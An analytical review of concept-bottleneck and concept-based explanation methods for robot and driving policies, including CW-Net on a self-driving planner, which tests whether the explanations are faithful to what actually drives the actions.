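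The explanations are the highest-scoring descriptions, regardless of how the transformer used them. To test whether these descriptions fitted the scene, Echterhoff and colleagues showed crowdworkers 50 short videos from each of two datasets, with three descriptions per video. For one dataset, all three descriptions were right in 23% of the ratings and none was right in 9%. For the other, the figures were 19% and 15%. These ratings are evidence about premise 3 but not premise 4.

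### What a side channel adds

The driving model's sensor history is a side channel, a route by which information reaches the action layer without passing through the concepts. Some researchers add one deliberately because their list of concepts is incomplete. With a residual r(o), like the ones that Zabounidis and colleagues tested in image classifiers, the policy becomes

π(a | o) = f(a | g(o), r(o))

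*Concept Learning for Interpretable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* compares policies with and without a residual in a game of tag between two teams of robots. The attackers try to reach a goal, and the defenders win by tagging them all or by holding out until time runs out. The defenders learn from reward, not from demonstrations, but their policies have the same structure as a bottleneck clone. The five groups of concepts are:

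- range, i.e., whether an opponent is close enough to tag
- strategy, i.e., whether the attackers are sweeping left, sweeping right or moving at random
- target, i.e., which opponent to pursue
- the relative orientation of each opponent
- the relative position of each opponent

The table shows how often the defenders won in simulation, with two robots per team.

| Concepts | Residual | Games won |
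|---|---|---|
| All five | None | 83% |
| Range, strategy and target | None | 23% |
| Range, strategy and target | 23 numbers | 51% |
| None | 128 numbers | 19% |

The residual more than doubled the win rate of the policy with three concepts, to 51%, although that figure is an average over training runs that varied widely. Adding the two missing concepts helped more. A side channel like the residual may still be the only option when nobody knows which concepts are missing.

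Orientation and position matter most for winning, but the policy with a residual can use them even though its explanation leaves them out. Someone reading its three scores would learn which opponent the robot was pursuing, but not what it had detected about that opponent's position. The researchers whitened the scores and the residual together to reduce the overlap between them, but this can't help with concepts that have no score.

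A side channel also limits what people can correct. The researchers moved the policies from simulation to real robots, which move differently, and played 20 games with each. The strict bottleneck's win rate fell to 25%, but rose to 95% when a program replaced every wrong concept score with the correct value. The policy with a residual won two games without corrections and none with them, because nobody could correct the numbers in the residual. The policy without concepts won seven games, more than either of the others won without corrections. It had learned to drive in circles and tag constantly, regardless of what its opponents did.

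### Correcting some scores but not others

The researchers then corrected only some of the strict bottleneck's scores.

| Scores corrected | Games won in simulation | Games won by real robots |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 25% |
| All five groups | 84% | 95% |
| Range, strategy and target | 84% | 20% |
| All except strategy | 81% | 60% |
| Orientation and position | 78% | 80% |

Some partial corrections led to fewer wins than no correction. In simulation, correcting only orientation and position reduced the win rate from 83% to 78%. On the real robots, correcting only range, strategy and target reduced it from 25% to 20%. It also seems odd that the real robots did better with two groups corrected than with four.

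None of these differences is strong evidence by itself. If each simulated result comes from 200 games (100 for each of two trained policies), the difference of 5 percentage points has a standard error of about 4 points. On the real robots, the drop from 25% to 20% is one game out of 20, and the gap between 60% and 80% is four. The rise from 5 wins to 19 with every score corrected, however, is far too large to be chance.

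Still, partial corrections are likely to do harm sometimes, because errors in two scores can cancel out. Suppose an action layer turns a robot by the difference between two scores, the direction of an opponent and the robot's own heading. The true values are 50° and 30°, so the robot should turn by 20°. A faulty sensor adds 15° to both, giving 65° and 45°, and the robot still turns by 20°. If someone corrects only the first score, the robot turns by 5°.

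More generally, if an action layer computes w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ and the two scores have errors e₁ and e₂, the error in the output is

w₁e₁ + w₂e₂

Correcting the first score leaves an error of w₂e₂, which can be larger than the original error if the two terms had partly cancelled. Training on g's own scores makes such cancellation more likely, because the loss depends on the resulting action and f can adjust to errors that regularly occur together. The combination of a corrected score and an uncorrected one may also be absent from f's training data.

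The researchers report two more specific explanations. Correcting range and target made the policy's strategy scores less accurate, and robots with only orientation and position corrected collided more often, which made them easier to tag. Both are effects on later timesteps. A correction changes what the robot does and therefore what it observes next, so a win rate combines the effect on one decision with everything that follows from it.

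Corrections can lower the win rate only by changing some of the policy's actions, so a lower win rate still supports the claim that the scores cause those actions. But it undermines the assumption that correcting a score always improves the policy, and with it the use of performance after corrections as a measure of faithfulness. It also means that the effect of one score depends on the values of the others, so a statement such as "the robot turned because of the opponent's position" is true only given the other scores at that timestep, including the wrong ones.

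A more useful way to check whether a score means what its name suggests is to change the score and see which action changes. When the researchers fixed the strategy score at "left", the defenders moved to intercept attackers on that side. When they set the range score to 1, the robots became much more likely to try to tag. Both responses fit the concepts' names. Forcing both defenders to pursue the same target lowered the win rate, as expected if the target score divides the work between them.

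Grupen (2023), in *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*, overwrites scores to test whether agents that learn together also cooperate. If overwriting an agent's scores for its teammate lowers performance, the agent was relying on information about the teammate, and if performance doesn't change, it was acting alone. In a game of capture the flag, one agent was affected only by changes to its scores for an attacking opponent and for its own team's flag, so Grupen concluded that it had become the defender. Performance can fall in this test even if the original scores were incorrect.

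### A decision tree over concepts

The scores that mattered are easier to identify when the action layer is a decision tree, as in the autopilots of the 1990s. *ConceptTree* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses one to choose skills for a robot arm, such as opening a microwave or moving an object to a cabinet. The training data come from an expert's sequence of skills for each of four household tasks, so this is behavioural cloning at the level of skills. Separate controllers, which the tree doesn't explain, move the arm.

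A language model proposes 11 to 21 concepts per task, and the researchers check them. The vision-language model GPT-5.1 then labels images for these concepts. To save money, it labels only the first of every 50 frames, and a program copies its labels to the other 49. A linear layer on top of a fixed image network learns a score between 0 and 1 for each concept. Training is partly joint, because the layer's loss also includes a term for predicting the expert's skill, but the researchers fit the tree afterwards, on the finished scores. Each node compares one score with a threshold, and the path from the root to a leaf is the explanation.

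The table shows the completion rate, which is the share of a task's skills that the policy chose correctly before its first mistake. All the methods could also use information from the previous step. The linear version uses the same concept scores as the tree.

| Task | Tree | Linear layer | Vision-language model choosing directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storing fruit and snacks | 95% | 100% | 43% |
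| Heating bread | 85% | 80% | 68% |
| Serving cola | 95% | 87% | 20% |
| Making coffee | 37% | 18% | 5% |

Without the scores from the previous step, the tree's completion rate for heating bread fell from 85% to 36%. In this task the robot needs the same skill at different stages, so the current scene doesn't always determine what to do next.

On average, the tree made three to six comparisons per decision, depending on the task, while the linear layer gave weight to at least 15 scores for each skill. Both are strict bottlenecks, but the tree's explanation is short enough to read and lists exactly the comparisons that led to the choice. Premises 1 and 4 therefore hold.

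Premise 3 remains the difficulty. In one example, the bread was already in the microwave and the robot should have closed the door, but the tree selected the skill for opening it. The score for "bread inside microwave" was 0.555, just under the tree's threshold of 0.578, and when the researchers set the score to 1, the tree selected the correct skill. A person who saw a score of 0.555 would probably conclude that the network had detected the bread. In another example, the threshold for "cabinet door open" was 0.29, so a score of 0.3 would have counted as open. The thresholds are whatever values separated the expert's skills in the training data, so an explanation should report them along with the names of the concepts.

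These examples don't show how often correcting a concept corrects the decision. To choose which score to change, Wen and colleagues start from the correct skill, find the closest path in the tree that leads to it, and edit the score where that path separates from the one the policy took. This is a sensible way to locate a fault, but it selects the edit most likely to succeed. A fairer test would correct every wrong score in a random sample of failures, then count how many wrong decisions became right and how many right decisions became wrong.

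The skill term in the loss also makes it harder to tell what the concept scores mean. For making coffee, raising its weight from 0 to 1 increased the completion rate from 44% to 80%, using the best tree depth for each setting. For cola, the same change reduced the rate from 90% to 75%. Wen and colleagues suggest that a strong skill term helps when the stages of a task look alike, but can distort the concepts. They don't report the accuracy of the concept scores at each weight, so the improvement for coffee could come from scores that detect their concepts better or from scores that also encode which stage the robot has reached.

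### Copying an agent instead of a person

The demonstrator can also be another neural network. In distillation, a student learns to reproduce the outputs of a larger teacher, usually to save computing time, though *Adaptive Test-Time Intervention for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) also lists interpretability among the reasons. For policies, this is behavioural cloning with a better record. A log of human driving contains only the action taken, whereas a teacher π_T supplies a probability for every action. The student π_S can learn from all of them:

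L = −(1/N) Σᵢ Σₐ π_T(a | oᵢ) log π_S(a | oᵢ)

The teacher can also provide its probabilities for any new observation, including those the student reaches through its own mistakes. This makes compounding errors easier to handle than when the demonstrations are a fixed set of human recordings.

In *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning via Concept-Based Policy Distillation*, Bekkemoen and Langseth (2025) distil trained agents into students made up of linear models that people can inspect. They tested the method on Car Racing, Pong, Breakout and Ms Pacman, and report that the students performed well, used the same features as the original agents and reproduced their behaviour in critical states.

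If the student is supposed to explain the teacher, the claim about features is the important one. Suppose the teacher is clone B from the earlier example, which repeats the driver's previous action, and the student has only the concept "obstacle ahead". The student would match B at 98% of timesteps, but its explanation would be wrong about B even though it accurately described the student.

Researchers can at least test for this when the demonstrator is a machine. They can remove the obstacle from the image, keep the previous action fixed, and run both networks on the result. The student would stop braking and B would not. They can't run this test on a human driver, because nobody can repeat a person's decision with only one thing changed and the person's memory the same as before.

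## A concept layer on a self-driving car's planner

CW-Net (Concept-Wrapper Network) replaces the last part of a self-driving car's planner with a network that judges each possible path by its concept scores. Eoin Kenny and colleagues at MIT and Motional, a robotaxi company, first described it in 2024 and published a later version in *Nature* in September 2026. They used an experimental planner, partly because its surprising behaviour would give them something to explain. In MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, Kenny calls CW-Net "causally faithful", meaning that the concepts the driver sees are the ones that determine the decision.

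### How the planner chooses a path

The planner is a modified version of DriveIRL. *Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Phan-Minh, Howington and colleagues, 2022) describes its tests in heavy traffic in Las Vegas. DriveIRL generates candidate paths for the car's next few seconds, removes unsafe ones with a simple filter and scores the rest. The scoring is the only learned step. It then passes the best path to the car's controller, which turns the path into steering and braking.

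The version beneath CW-Net learned from 80 hours of human driving. It chooses a path in four steps:

1. A generator uses fixed rules to produce 143 smooth candidates that lead to different points along the route.
2. A scene encoder, trained beforehand to predict how road users will move, turns the surroundings into a list of numbers. It also proposes 3 candidates, for a total of 146.
3. Another encoder combines the scene with each candidate i to give a separate representation, zᵢ, for each pair.
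4. A reward model, R, turns each zᵢ into a single number, rᵢ, and the planner takes the candidate with the highest.

During training, the rewards determine the probability of each candidate:

P(i) = exp(rᵢ) / Σₖ exp(rₖ)

Training raises the probability of the candidate closest to what the human driver did. According to *TreeIRL* (2025), DriveIRL excludes candidates that would collide with other road users, then measures closeness by position and velocity. The loss for one scene is −log P(i*), where i* is the closest candidate. This has the same form as the behavioural cloning loss, with candidates as the actions. The "reward" is therefore whatever number makes the human's choice likely, and it needn't correspond to anything the driver wanted, even though the method is called inverse reinforcement learning.

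### Adding the concepts

Kenny and colleagues froze the generator and both encoders, then replaced the reward model with two small networks. A concept classifier, C, computes concept scores for each pair of scene and candidate, and a new reward model, R′, uses only those scores:

rᵢ = R′(C(zᵢ))

This is a concept bottleneck added to a finished planner. Two losses with equal weight train it:

L = ½ (L_concept + L_trajectory)

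The concept loss penalises scores that differ from the labels. The trajectory loss penalises CW-Net for choosing a different candidate from the original planner, so CW-Net learns to copy the planner rather than the human drivers. When CW-Net controls the car, its concepts can explain its own choice of path, but they don't establish whether the original planner would have chosen the same path for the same reason.

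Kenny and colleagues also built a simpler version, in which the original planner drives and a concept classifier runs alongside it. The classifier is a probe, since its output doesn't affect the car. They acknowledge that this version may be less faithful, but argue that such explanations are often faithful anyway. To support this, they cite two well-known methods for attributing outputs to input features, which are weak evidence about concept classifiers.

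They trained CW-Net with two sets of labels:

| Examples | Concepts |
|---|---|
| 500,000 | Turning left, turning right, going straight, slow, stopped, approaching a stopped vehicle, at an intersection, within 3 metres of another vehicle |
| 3 million | Slow (1 to 2 metres per second), stopped, fast (above 2), following a vehicle, at an intersection, in a pick-up and drop-off zone, close to a stop sign, traffic light, pedestrian or cyclist |

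Each example came with 141 candidates, giving between 70.5 million and 423 million training pairs. MIT News reports that the published version used 130 million training examples.

Five of the eight concepts in the smaller set describe what the car itself is doing, so only the last three could do much to help a driver understand why the car stopped.

### Good driving with poor concept scores

Kenny and colleagues compared CW-Net with the original planner in simulation, using nuPlan, a large set of recorded drives. When following a lane or slowing from high speed, the original planner covered over 93% of the distance the human driver had covered, avoided collisions in over 90% of cases and was less than a metre from the human's position after 5 seconds. It did worse when starting from a stop, covering 74% of the distance and avoiding collisions in 81% of cases. CW-Net's results differed from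 these by less than 0.01 (under 1%) on average.

The concept scores were much less accurate. On held-out examples from both sets, the averages over concepts were:

| Measure | Average |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | 54% |
| Precision (share of detections that were correct) | 23% |
| Recall (share of true cases detected) | 77% |
| F1 | 0.31 |

The classifier was therefore usually wrong when it predicted that a concept was present. Its performance varied widely by concept, with an F1 of 0.82 for "slow" and about 0 for "close to a cyclist".

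All the information CW-Net uses about the scene and the candidates has to pass through these scores. If the scores match their labels this badly and the car still drives as well as before, the scores probably carry a good deal of other information. Even if the two planners chose different paths and matched only in their average results, CW-Net would still need information about each candidate to avoid collisions and follow the route, and the concept labels supply very little of it.

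### Can the labels rank the candidates?

All the candidates for a scene probably share the labels of the recorded drive. Kenny and colleagues describe annotating each recorded example, and they define the labels by what the recorded car was doing or what was near it, never by anything about a candidate. The concept loss covers every candidate, but they don't mention relabelling the candidates.

If so, the labels can't rank the candidates. A perfectly accurate classifier would give all 146 the same scores, so R′ would give them the same reward and each would have a probability of 1/146, or 0.7%. The trajectory penalty would be log 146, about 4.98, which is no better than guessing. CW-Net can only reduce this penalty by giving different scores to candidates with identical labels, so the two losses conflict.

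If R′ is sensitive enough, the small difference between a score of 0.903 for one candidate and 0.901 for another could decide which path the car takes, even though a display in whole percentages would show 90% for both. More accurate concept scores wouldn't solve this problem, because the choice would still depend on small variations that the labels don't explain.

Suppose instead that Kenny and colleagues did relabel every candidate. The smaller set allows three values for steering, two for speed and two for each of the other three concepts. That makes 3 × 2 × 2³ = 48 combinations, so many of the 146 candidates would have to share one. The larger set has no steering concepts, so left and right turns would get different labels only if one took the car closer to something on the list.

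A concept that has the same score for every candidate can still affect the choice. Let v be the score for "approaching a stopped vehicle" and s the score for "stopped", and suppose that

R′ = 3vs + (1 − s)

One candidate stops (s = 0.8) and the other drives on (s = 0.1). If v is 0.9 for both, their rewards are 2.36 and 1.17, so the car stops. If v is 0 for both, the rewards are 0.2 and 0.9, so it drives on. "Approaching a stopped vehicle" therefore correctly explains the stop, but only because s differs between the candidates. Someone who saw only the chosen candidate's scores couldn't tell which score mattered. They would have to compare those scores with the rejected candidate's or change them by hand.

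Tomov (2026), one of CW-Net's senior authors, writes for Motional in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* that the explanations directly determine driving behaviour. The scores do determine it when CW-Net is driving. That doesn't show that the concepts the scores are named after determine it, and the argument about the candidates gives a specific reason to doubt that they do.

### Measuring the effect of each concept

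*Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (Rountree, Verma and colleagues, 2026) tests the claim of faithfulness for CW-Net on two simpler tasks by measuring how much of the output depends on the concepts that hold. The group includes Julie Shah, another of CW-Net's senior authors. In one task, a simulated aircraft follows another through a series of manoeuvres, and exactly two of the four concepts (lead pursuit, lag pursuit, climb and dive) hold at any time. The other is CarRacing, a driving game with the concepts left, right and straight.

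For the aircraft, they compared inputs whose labels differed in one respect, for example climbing in lead pursuit and climbing in lag pursuit. They mixed the concept scores from the two kinds of input, ran the action layer on the mixtures and measured how far each concept's score moved the output (IEⱼ). They then calculated the share that came from concepts labelled as present:

ρ_active = Σ_{j present} ‖IEⱼ‖ / Σₖ ‖IEₖ‖

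The calculation for each concept uses comparisons in which that concept's label stays the same. In the example, "climb" applies throughout and "dive" never does, so the output wouldn't change if the scores contained only the labels' information.

The table compares CW-Net with CCW-Net, a redesigned network whose training penalises effects from absent concepts. The error is the mean squared difference between each network's actions and the actions it was trained to copy.

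| Task | Network | Effect from present concepts | Error in actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | CW-Net | 50.0% | 0.122 |
| Aircraft | CCW-Net | 94.5% | 0.125 |
| CarRacing | CW-Net | 33.1% | 0.0015 |
| CarRacing | CCW-Net | 89.8% | 0.0419 |

In CW-Net, the active concepts' shares of the effect are what we would expect if it were spread evenly over all the concepts, since two of four concepts hold in the aircraft task and one of three in CarRacing. Although CW-Net's concept scores were at least 90% accurate in both tasks, someone who read only the names of the active concepts would have missed half of the effect on the aircraft's controls and two-thirds of the effect on the car's.

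CW-Net's error in copying the actions in CarRacing was also about 28 times smaller than CCW-Net's. "Left" doesn't specify how far to turn the wheel, so CW-Net may have achieved this by encoding the details across all three scores. Rountree and colleagues found that both policies could complete the track, so the extra precision may not have mattered much in practice.

Most of the improvement in faithfulness came from CCW-Net's architecture, in which an absent concept contributes almost nothing to the output. Without the extra training penalties, the shares were still 88.1% for the aircraft and 87.5% for CarRacing. The method depends on accurate labels. In a separate test on the aircraft task, making 10% of the labels wrong reduced the share from 97.3% to 71.6%, while concept accuracy hardly changed.

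I think the measure is too strict in counting any effect from an absent concept as a fault. A car can reasonably drive on because there is no pedestrian ahead. A low share is a strong objection to an explanation that lists only active concepts, but a weaker one to an explanation that shows all the scores. Neither task involves ranking candidates, so we can't infer the share on the road from these results. But the results do show that CW-Net's design doesn't guarantee a high share, even when its concept scores are accurate.

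### The phantom stop beside a cone

The stops beside the traffic cone took place on a private test track. Tomov reports that the car still stopped after the researchers removed the cone, which alone showed that the driver was wrong to blame it. CW-Net's high score for "approaching a stopped vehicle" suggested another cause. Tomov concludes that the planner was "hallucinating" a stopped vehicle on the basis of its training data.

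Problems with the trajectory generator could also explain the score. Kenny and colleagues compared the car's concept scores in a large car park and on an open test track. The scores for turning were higher in the car park, as they should have been. The score for approaching a stopped vehicle was higher on the open track, which they attribute to such problems. *TreeIRL* reports that most of the candidates from DriveIRL's generator accelerate or decelerate too much for the situation.

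CW-Net scores pairs of scene and candidate, so a candidate that brakes hard on an empty road may look similar to the recorded approaches to stopped vehicles. The high score could then be a result of the braking rather than its cause. The researchers could test this by replaying the scene with an extra candidate that drives on at normal speed. If the score fell and the car chose the new candidate, the fault would lie mainly with the generator.

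Either way, the driver would have learned that the car was likely to stop even without the cone, which is useful to know. But an engineer trying to fix a hallucinated vehicle might look in the wrong part of the system.

### The cyclist the planner ignored

The car also stopped consistently when it approached a cyclist, so the safety driver believed the planner was responding to the cyclist. CW-Net's scores suggested that it wasn't. According to MIT News, the planner had chosen a path that would have led to a collision, and the car stopped only because an emergency braking procedure took over when it got too close. Tomov says the car's other systems had detected the cyclist properly. The driver became more cautious around the cyclist after seeing the explanation, and later analysis showed that this was justified.

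This is the most valuable of the road cases because the driver's mistake could have been dangerous. It also shows the limits of what CW-Net explains. Tomov writes that if the car brakes, a concept triggered the braking, but here the braking came from outside the planner and no concept triggered it.

Other software can also make smaller changes to the planner's decisions. *Lab2Car* (Heim, Suárez-Ruiz and colleagues, 2024) describes a wrapper with which Motional's engineers put experimental planners on the road. The wrapper treats the planner's path as a rough sketch, adds limits based on the road and detected obstacles, and computes a new path within those limits. In simulation, with a different planner that imitates human driving, these limits reduced front collisions from 0.057 per scenario to 0.008. On a test track, when the limits for moving obstacles were removed, that planner twice failed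 to stop for a vehicle ahead and the safety driver had to take over. This never happened with the limits in place. An explanation of the planner's path may therefore explain little of what the car finally does.

Kenny and colleagues argue that poor concept detection is informative. For example, if a planner can't distinguish red lights from green ones, CW-Net's failure to detect red lights would help explain why the car doesn't stop. They expect better planners to separate more concepts without being trained to do so, which would make such failures rarer.

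The cyclist case only partly supports this argument. On held-out data, CW-Net almost never detected cyclists correctly, so its score near a real cyclist would have been wrong whether or not the planner was about to hit them. A classifier can also fail because it had too few examples or poor labels, even if the encoder represents cyclists well. The planner's choice of a path that would have led to a collision confirmed the explanation. Without that evidence, the low score would have been a good reason to investigate, but it would not have established anything about the planner.

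The argument is less convincing for false detections. The car strongly tended to wrongly report "stopped" and "within 3 metres of another vehicle". Kenny and colleagues suggest that the planner confuses its surroundings with training examples of these situations, which could explain why it drove so slowly, though they say confirming this would require lengthy validation. The classifier could also be the cause, because they trained it with a loss designed to counteract imbalances in the data, and such losses can make a classifier report rare concepts too often.

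### The parked cars

In the parked-car case, the original planner was driving and the concept classifier only ran alongside it, so the claim of causal faithfulness doesn't apply. The explanation may still have been correct, but it needs the same kind of evidence as an explanation from any other probe. The classifier also reported "within 3 metres of another vehicle", the concept that best fits parked cars, far too often.

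### Do the explanations correct people's beliefs?

The road cases involved very few people, so Kenny and colleagues ran an online study with 120 participants. Everyone watched videos of the three cases. One group saw CW-Net's explanation for each case, and the other was told only that the car had learned to drive from human experts. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with the driver's original, mistaken belief. The average was 3.37 with CW-Net's explanations and 5.46 without them.

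That is a large difference, and it moved the average from agreement to mild disagreement. But participants could disagree with the driver's belief without understanding the real cause. Kenny and colleagues chose not to ask about the correct belief because the explanations practically stated it, and people might have just agreed. The question they did ask has the same problem, because someone who has just read that the car detected a stopped vehicle has an obvious reason to stop blaming the cone, whether or not the explanation is true.

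The study therefore doesn't measure faithfulness. A false explanation naming another cause might have lowered agreement just as much. A better control group would have seen equally specific explanations with the wrong concepts. If these had changed people's minds just as much, the result would be evidence that people trust concept explanations, but not that they can recognise good ones.

The driver had also been wrong in all three cases, so any explanation that made people doubt the driver would have looked helpful. The study had no case in which the driver was right and the display suggested a false cause. Knowing what happens then is just as important, because CW-Net, with a precision of 23%, will often report a concept that doesn't hold.

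The later version of the research seems to address part of this. MIT News reports that larger online studies used situations recorded on Las Vegas roads, and that CW-Net's explanations significantly improved how well people predicted what the car would do. Prediction is a better test than agreement because participants can be right or wrong, but it still doesn't test faithfulness. If a score for "approaching a stopped vehicle" rises whenever the car is about to stop, it will help people predict stops even if it only detects a path that involves braking.

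The Rundown AI's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars* reports that the researchers describe CW-Net on their project page as a proof of concept and say that drivers needed time to interpret the probabilities. A safety driver who sees the same stop several times on a test track can study the display and adjust, but a driver who meets the cyclist for the first time may have only a second or two to notice that a probability is low when it should be high.

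## Concepts a policy encodes but need not use

CW-Net's choice of path has to come from its concept scores, whatever those scores measure. Most large robot policies have no such restriction. A policy may contain accurate information about a concept, because engineers trained it to or because the information was in its input anyway, and still choose its actions without using that information.

A concept can be decodable, taught or used, and these properties are easy to confuse. A concept is decodable if a probe can recover it from the policy's internal representation. It is taught if the training loss rewarded the policy for encoding it. It is used if changing it would change the policy's action. Teaching a concept normally makes it decodable but does not guarantee that the policy uses it.

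### Labels for whole episodes

In *ConceptACT*, Karalus and Schwenker (2026) taught concepts to ACT (Action Chunking with Transformers), a robot policy that learns from demonstrations and predicts a short sequence of actions at a time. They did this so that the robot would need fewer demonstrations, not to explain its behaviour.

The demonstrator labels each episode once, and a program copies the labels to every timestep. The finished policy does not need the labels. In the sorting task, the robot must put an object in one of two areas according to a rule that combines shape and colour. The labels record the object's shape (one of three), its colour (one of four) and where it was picked up (one of five places). In the ordering task, the robot places three objects in a sequence that satisfies several rules, such as which colours may be next to each other. The labels record each object's shape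 and colour, and the order.

The concepts enter through a new layer at the end of ACT's encoder, which combines the camera images with the positions of the robot's joints. The encoder represents these as a list of S vectors, most of which describe a patch of an image. For each group of concepts, such as the colours, the layer does the following:

1. It stores a key vector k_c and a value vector v_c for each colour c, both learned in training.
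2. It turns each vector x_s in the list into a query q_s and compares the query with the keys. This gives attention weights that add up to 1 over the colours: α_sc = exp(q_s · k_c / √d) / Σ_j exp(q_s · k_j / √d), where d is the length of the vectors.
3. It averages the weights over the list to get one score per colour. The training loss penalises scores that disagree with the label.
4. It mixes the value vectors in proportion to the weights, o_s = Σ_c α_sc v_c, and passes on both o_s and the original x_s.

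The last step lets the policy bypass the concepts. The Concept Transformer, which this layer adapts, outputs only the mixture, so the weights on the concepts determine its output. ConceptACT also passes on x_s, and Karalus and Schwenker acknowledge that the next part of the network could in theory ignore the concepts.

They trained each method ten times and tested it on a real robot arm. The table gives the probability that a random run of ConceptACT beats a random run of another method, where 0.5 means no difference.

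| Compared with | Sorting | Ordering |
|---|---|---|
| ACT without concepts | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| ACT with a written description of the objects | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| ACT with a written description that omits their properties | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| ACT with an auxiliary loss for predicting the labels | 0.79 | 0.93 |

The auxiliary-loss version learned from the same labels through small networks attached to the encoder's output. It usually did worse than ACT without concepts, with only a 0.31 probability of beating it on sorting and 0.13 on ordering. Training a policy to encode a concept therefore doesn't guarantee that its actions will improve.

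ConceptACT also learned the sorting task faster, though it's hard to say by how much. Karalus and Schwenker report that it reached its final performance about 6,000 steps earlier than ACT, which they call a 40% reduction. But 6,000 steps would be 60% of a 10,000-step run, and they tested the robot only every 3,000 steps.

The ConceptACT experiments measure performance and don't test any explanation. They also don't establish that the labels caused the improvement, because they include no control with the same new layer but no concept loss, and none with the labels shuffled between episodes. However, ordinary ACT often dropped objects on the border between the two areas and ConceptACT never did, which suggests that ConceptACT's policy used the concepts.

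A direct test would shift the colour weights from red to blue while the robot carries a red cube, in a case where the rule sends the two colours to different areas. If the robot changed its destination, the colour weights would help explain which area it chose. They still couldn't explain the timing of its movements, because the labels, like those for the Minecraft briefings, never change within an episode.

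### Policies that put the next step into words

Some policies produce a sentence or phrase before they act. Thought Cloning (2023) trains an agent in a simulated grid world on demonstrations paired with written thoughts. The agent generates a thought, then chooses an action based on the thought and what it observes. RT-H (2024), which controls a robot arm, predicts a short description of the next movement, such as "move arm forward", then computes the action from that description, the task and the camera image. The words are much easier to read than attention weights, and a person can correct the robot by replacing them.

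The words are still not a bottleneck, because the part of the network that computes the action also receives the observation. In the demonstrations, the stated step nearly always agrees with what the image suggests, so a network can fit them well while relying mostly on the image. An experimenter can test this by keeping the image fixed, substituting a different feasible step, and counting how often the robot follows it.

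The phrase "move arm forward" hardly explains why a robot's arm moved forward, even if the robot always follows the phrase. A thought such as "the door is locked, so I need the key" would be more informative, but it would explain the agent's behaviour only if replacing it changed what the agent does.

### Instructions that hardly affect the target

Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, applied this kind of substitution to instructions, which a policy receives rather than generates. They tested two vision-language-action models, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, and two world-action models, FastWAM and LingBot-VA. A vision-language-action model starts as a vision-language model and then learns, mostly from demonstrations, to output robot actions from camera images and a written instruction. The training of a world-action model includes predicting how the scene will change.

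In the simulated benchmark LIBERO-Object, each scene comes with an instruction such as "pick up the ketchup and place it in the basket". All four models succeeded in at least 98% of trials with the original instructions. Jiang and colleagues then changed the instruction to name another object that the robot could see and reach, such as milk, and left the scene unchanged. They also ran the two vision-language-action models on a real robot in six scenes. The table shows which object the robot tried to pick up.

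| Setting | Model | Newly named object | Original object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | π0.5 | 13.0% | 86.5% |
| Simulation | GR00T N1.7 | 1.3% | 96.5% |
| Simulation | FastWAM | 0.5% | 98.3% |
| Simulation | LingBot-VA | 1.8% | 96.3% |
| Real robot | π0.5 | 10.8% | 80.8% |
| Real robot | GR00T N1.7 | 4.2% | 94.2% |

Yet a linear probe on π0.5 or GR00T N1.7 could identify the newly named object almost perfectly. The probe used the network's vectors at the positions of the words in the instruction, one of which was "milk". Its accuracy therefore shows that the network had not erased the word as it processed the instruction, but not that the word influenced the choice of object. The data for the probes also covered only 60 combinations of scene and target in simulation and 36 on the real robot.

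π0.5 did not need the original noun either. When Jiang and colleagues replaced the objects in the instruction with random nouns, such as "volcano" or "trophy", it still completed the original LIBERO-Object task 96.6% of the time, compared with 98.2% before. The robot would almost always have picked up the ketchup without the word "ketchup" in the instruction, so "it picked up the ketchup because the instruction named ketchup" would be a poor explanation, even though it would fit both the robot's behaviour and the probe's output in nearly every trial under normal conditions.

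But the models do respond to language. Replacing the whole instruction with a random sentence reduced π0.5's success on LIBERO-Object to 64.9%. On LIBERO-Goal, where the tasks differ in their goals, random nouns reduced it from 98.0% to 81.5% and random sentences to 11.7%. Language probably matters less on LIBERO-Object because the scene is enough to predict which object the demonstrator picked up, so using the noun does little to reduce the behavioural cloning loss. When the scene doesn't determine the task, the policy needs the instruction. A policy can therefore use a concept in some scenes but not others, and test results from one set of scenes may not apply to another.

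Replacing a visible object named in the instruction with another visible object also changed the network's intermediate action predictions, and changed them more than replacing it with an object outside the scene did. Jiang and colleagues point out that this doesn't mean the predictions moved towards the new target. A word can affect an action in ways that don't match the word's meaning.

They looked inside the networks for an explanation but did not establish a cause. After fine-tuning on the robot tasks, π0.5's representations of the instructions varied more with the scene and less with the target than before. They also used the network's attention to estimate how much the instruction contributed to the action. For π0.5, this share was 26–28% on LIBERO, about 10% on the real robot and less than 2% on RoboTwin 2.0, another simulated benchmark. π0.5 could evidently ignore the named target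 on LIBERO even with a share of over a quarter, so the share is not a reliable measure of whether a policy follows the instruction.

### Sensitivity to a concept, with uncertainty

A derivative is more informative than a probe because it estimates whether a small change to the internal representation would change the output. In *Trustworthy Conceptual Explanations for Neural Networks in Robot Decision-Making*, Sagar, Taparia and colleagues (2024) adapted Kim and colleagues' concept activation vectors to robots. Their method, BaTCAVe (Bayesian Testing with Concept Activation Vectors), also covers continuous actions. A user chooses the actions to explain, such as fast upward movements, and supplies examples with and without a concept.

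Where Kim and colleagues fit one boundary and use one direction, BaTCAVe estimates a probability distribution over directions. It then draws R of them, v₁ to v_R, and tests each on a set of inputs X:

score = (1 / (R·|X|)) Σ_x Σ_r 1[∇h(f(x)) · v_r > 0]

Here f(x) is the internal representation of input x, h computes the chosen output from that representation, and 1[…] is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The score is the share of cases in which a small step towards the concept would increase the output. Sagar and colleagues also report a standard deviation as the score's uncertainty. They advise against trusting an explanation if the boundary separates the examples poorly, and consider an explanation precise only if the boundary is accurate and the uncertainty is low.

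They applied BaTCAVe to behavioural clones that control a simulated robot arm using sensor readings. The "concepts" were four groups of inputs: information about the object, the position of the arm's end, its orientation, and how far the gripper was open. When the task was to lift a cube, the scores for upward movement were:

| Concept | Score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Object | 0.98 | 0.10 |
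| Position | 0.99 | 0.04 |
| Orientation | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| Gripper | 0.39 | 0.48 |

This suggests which sensors matter, but not what it was about the cube that made the arm rise.

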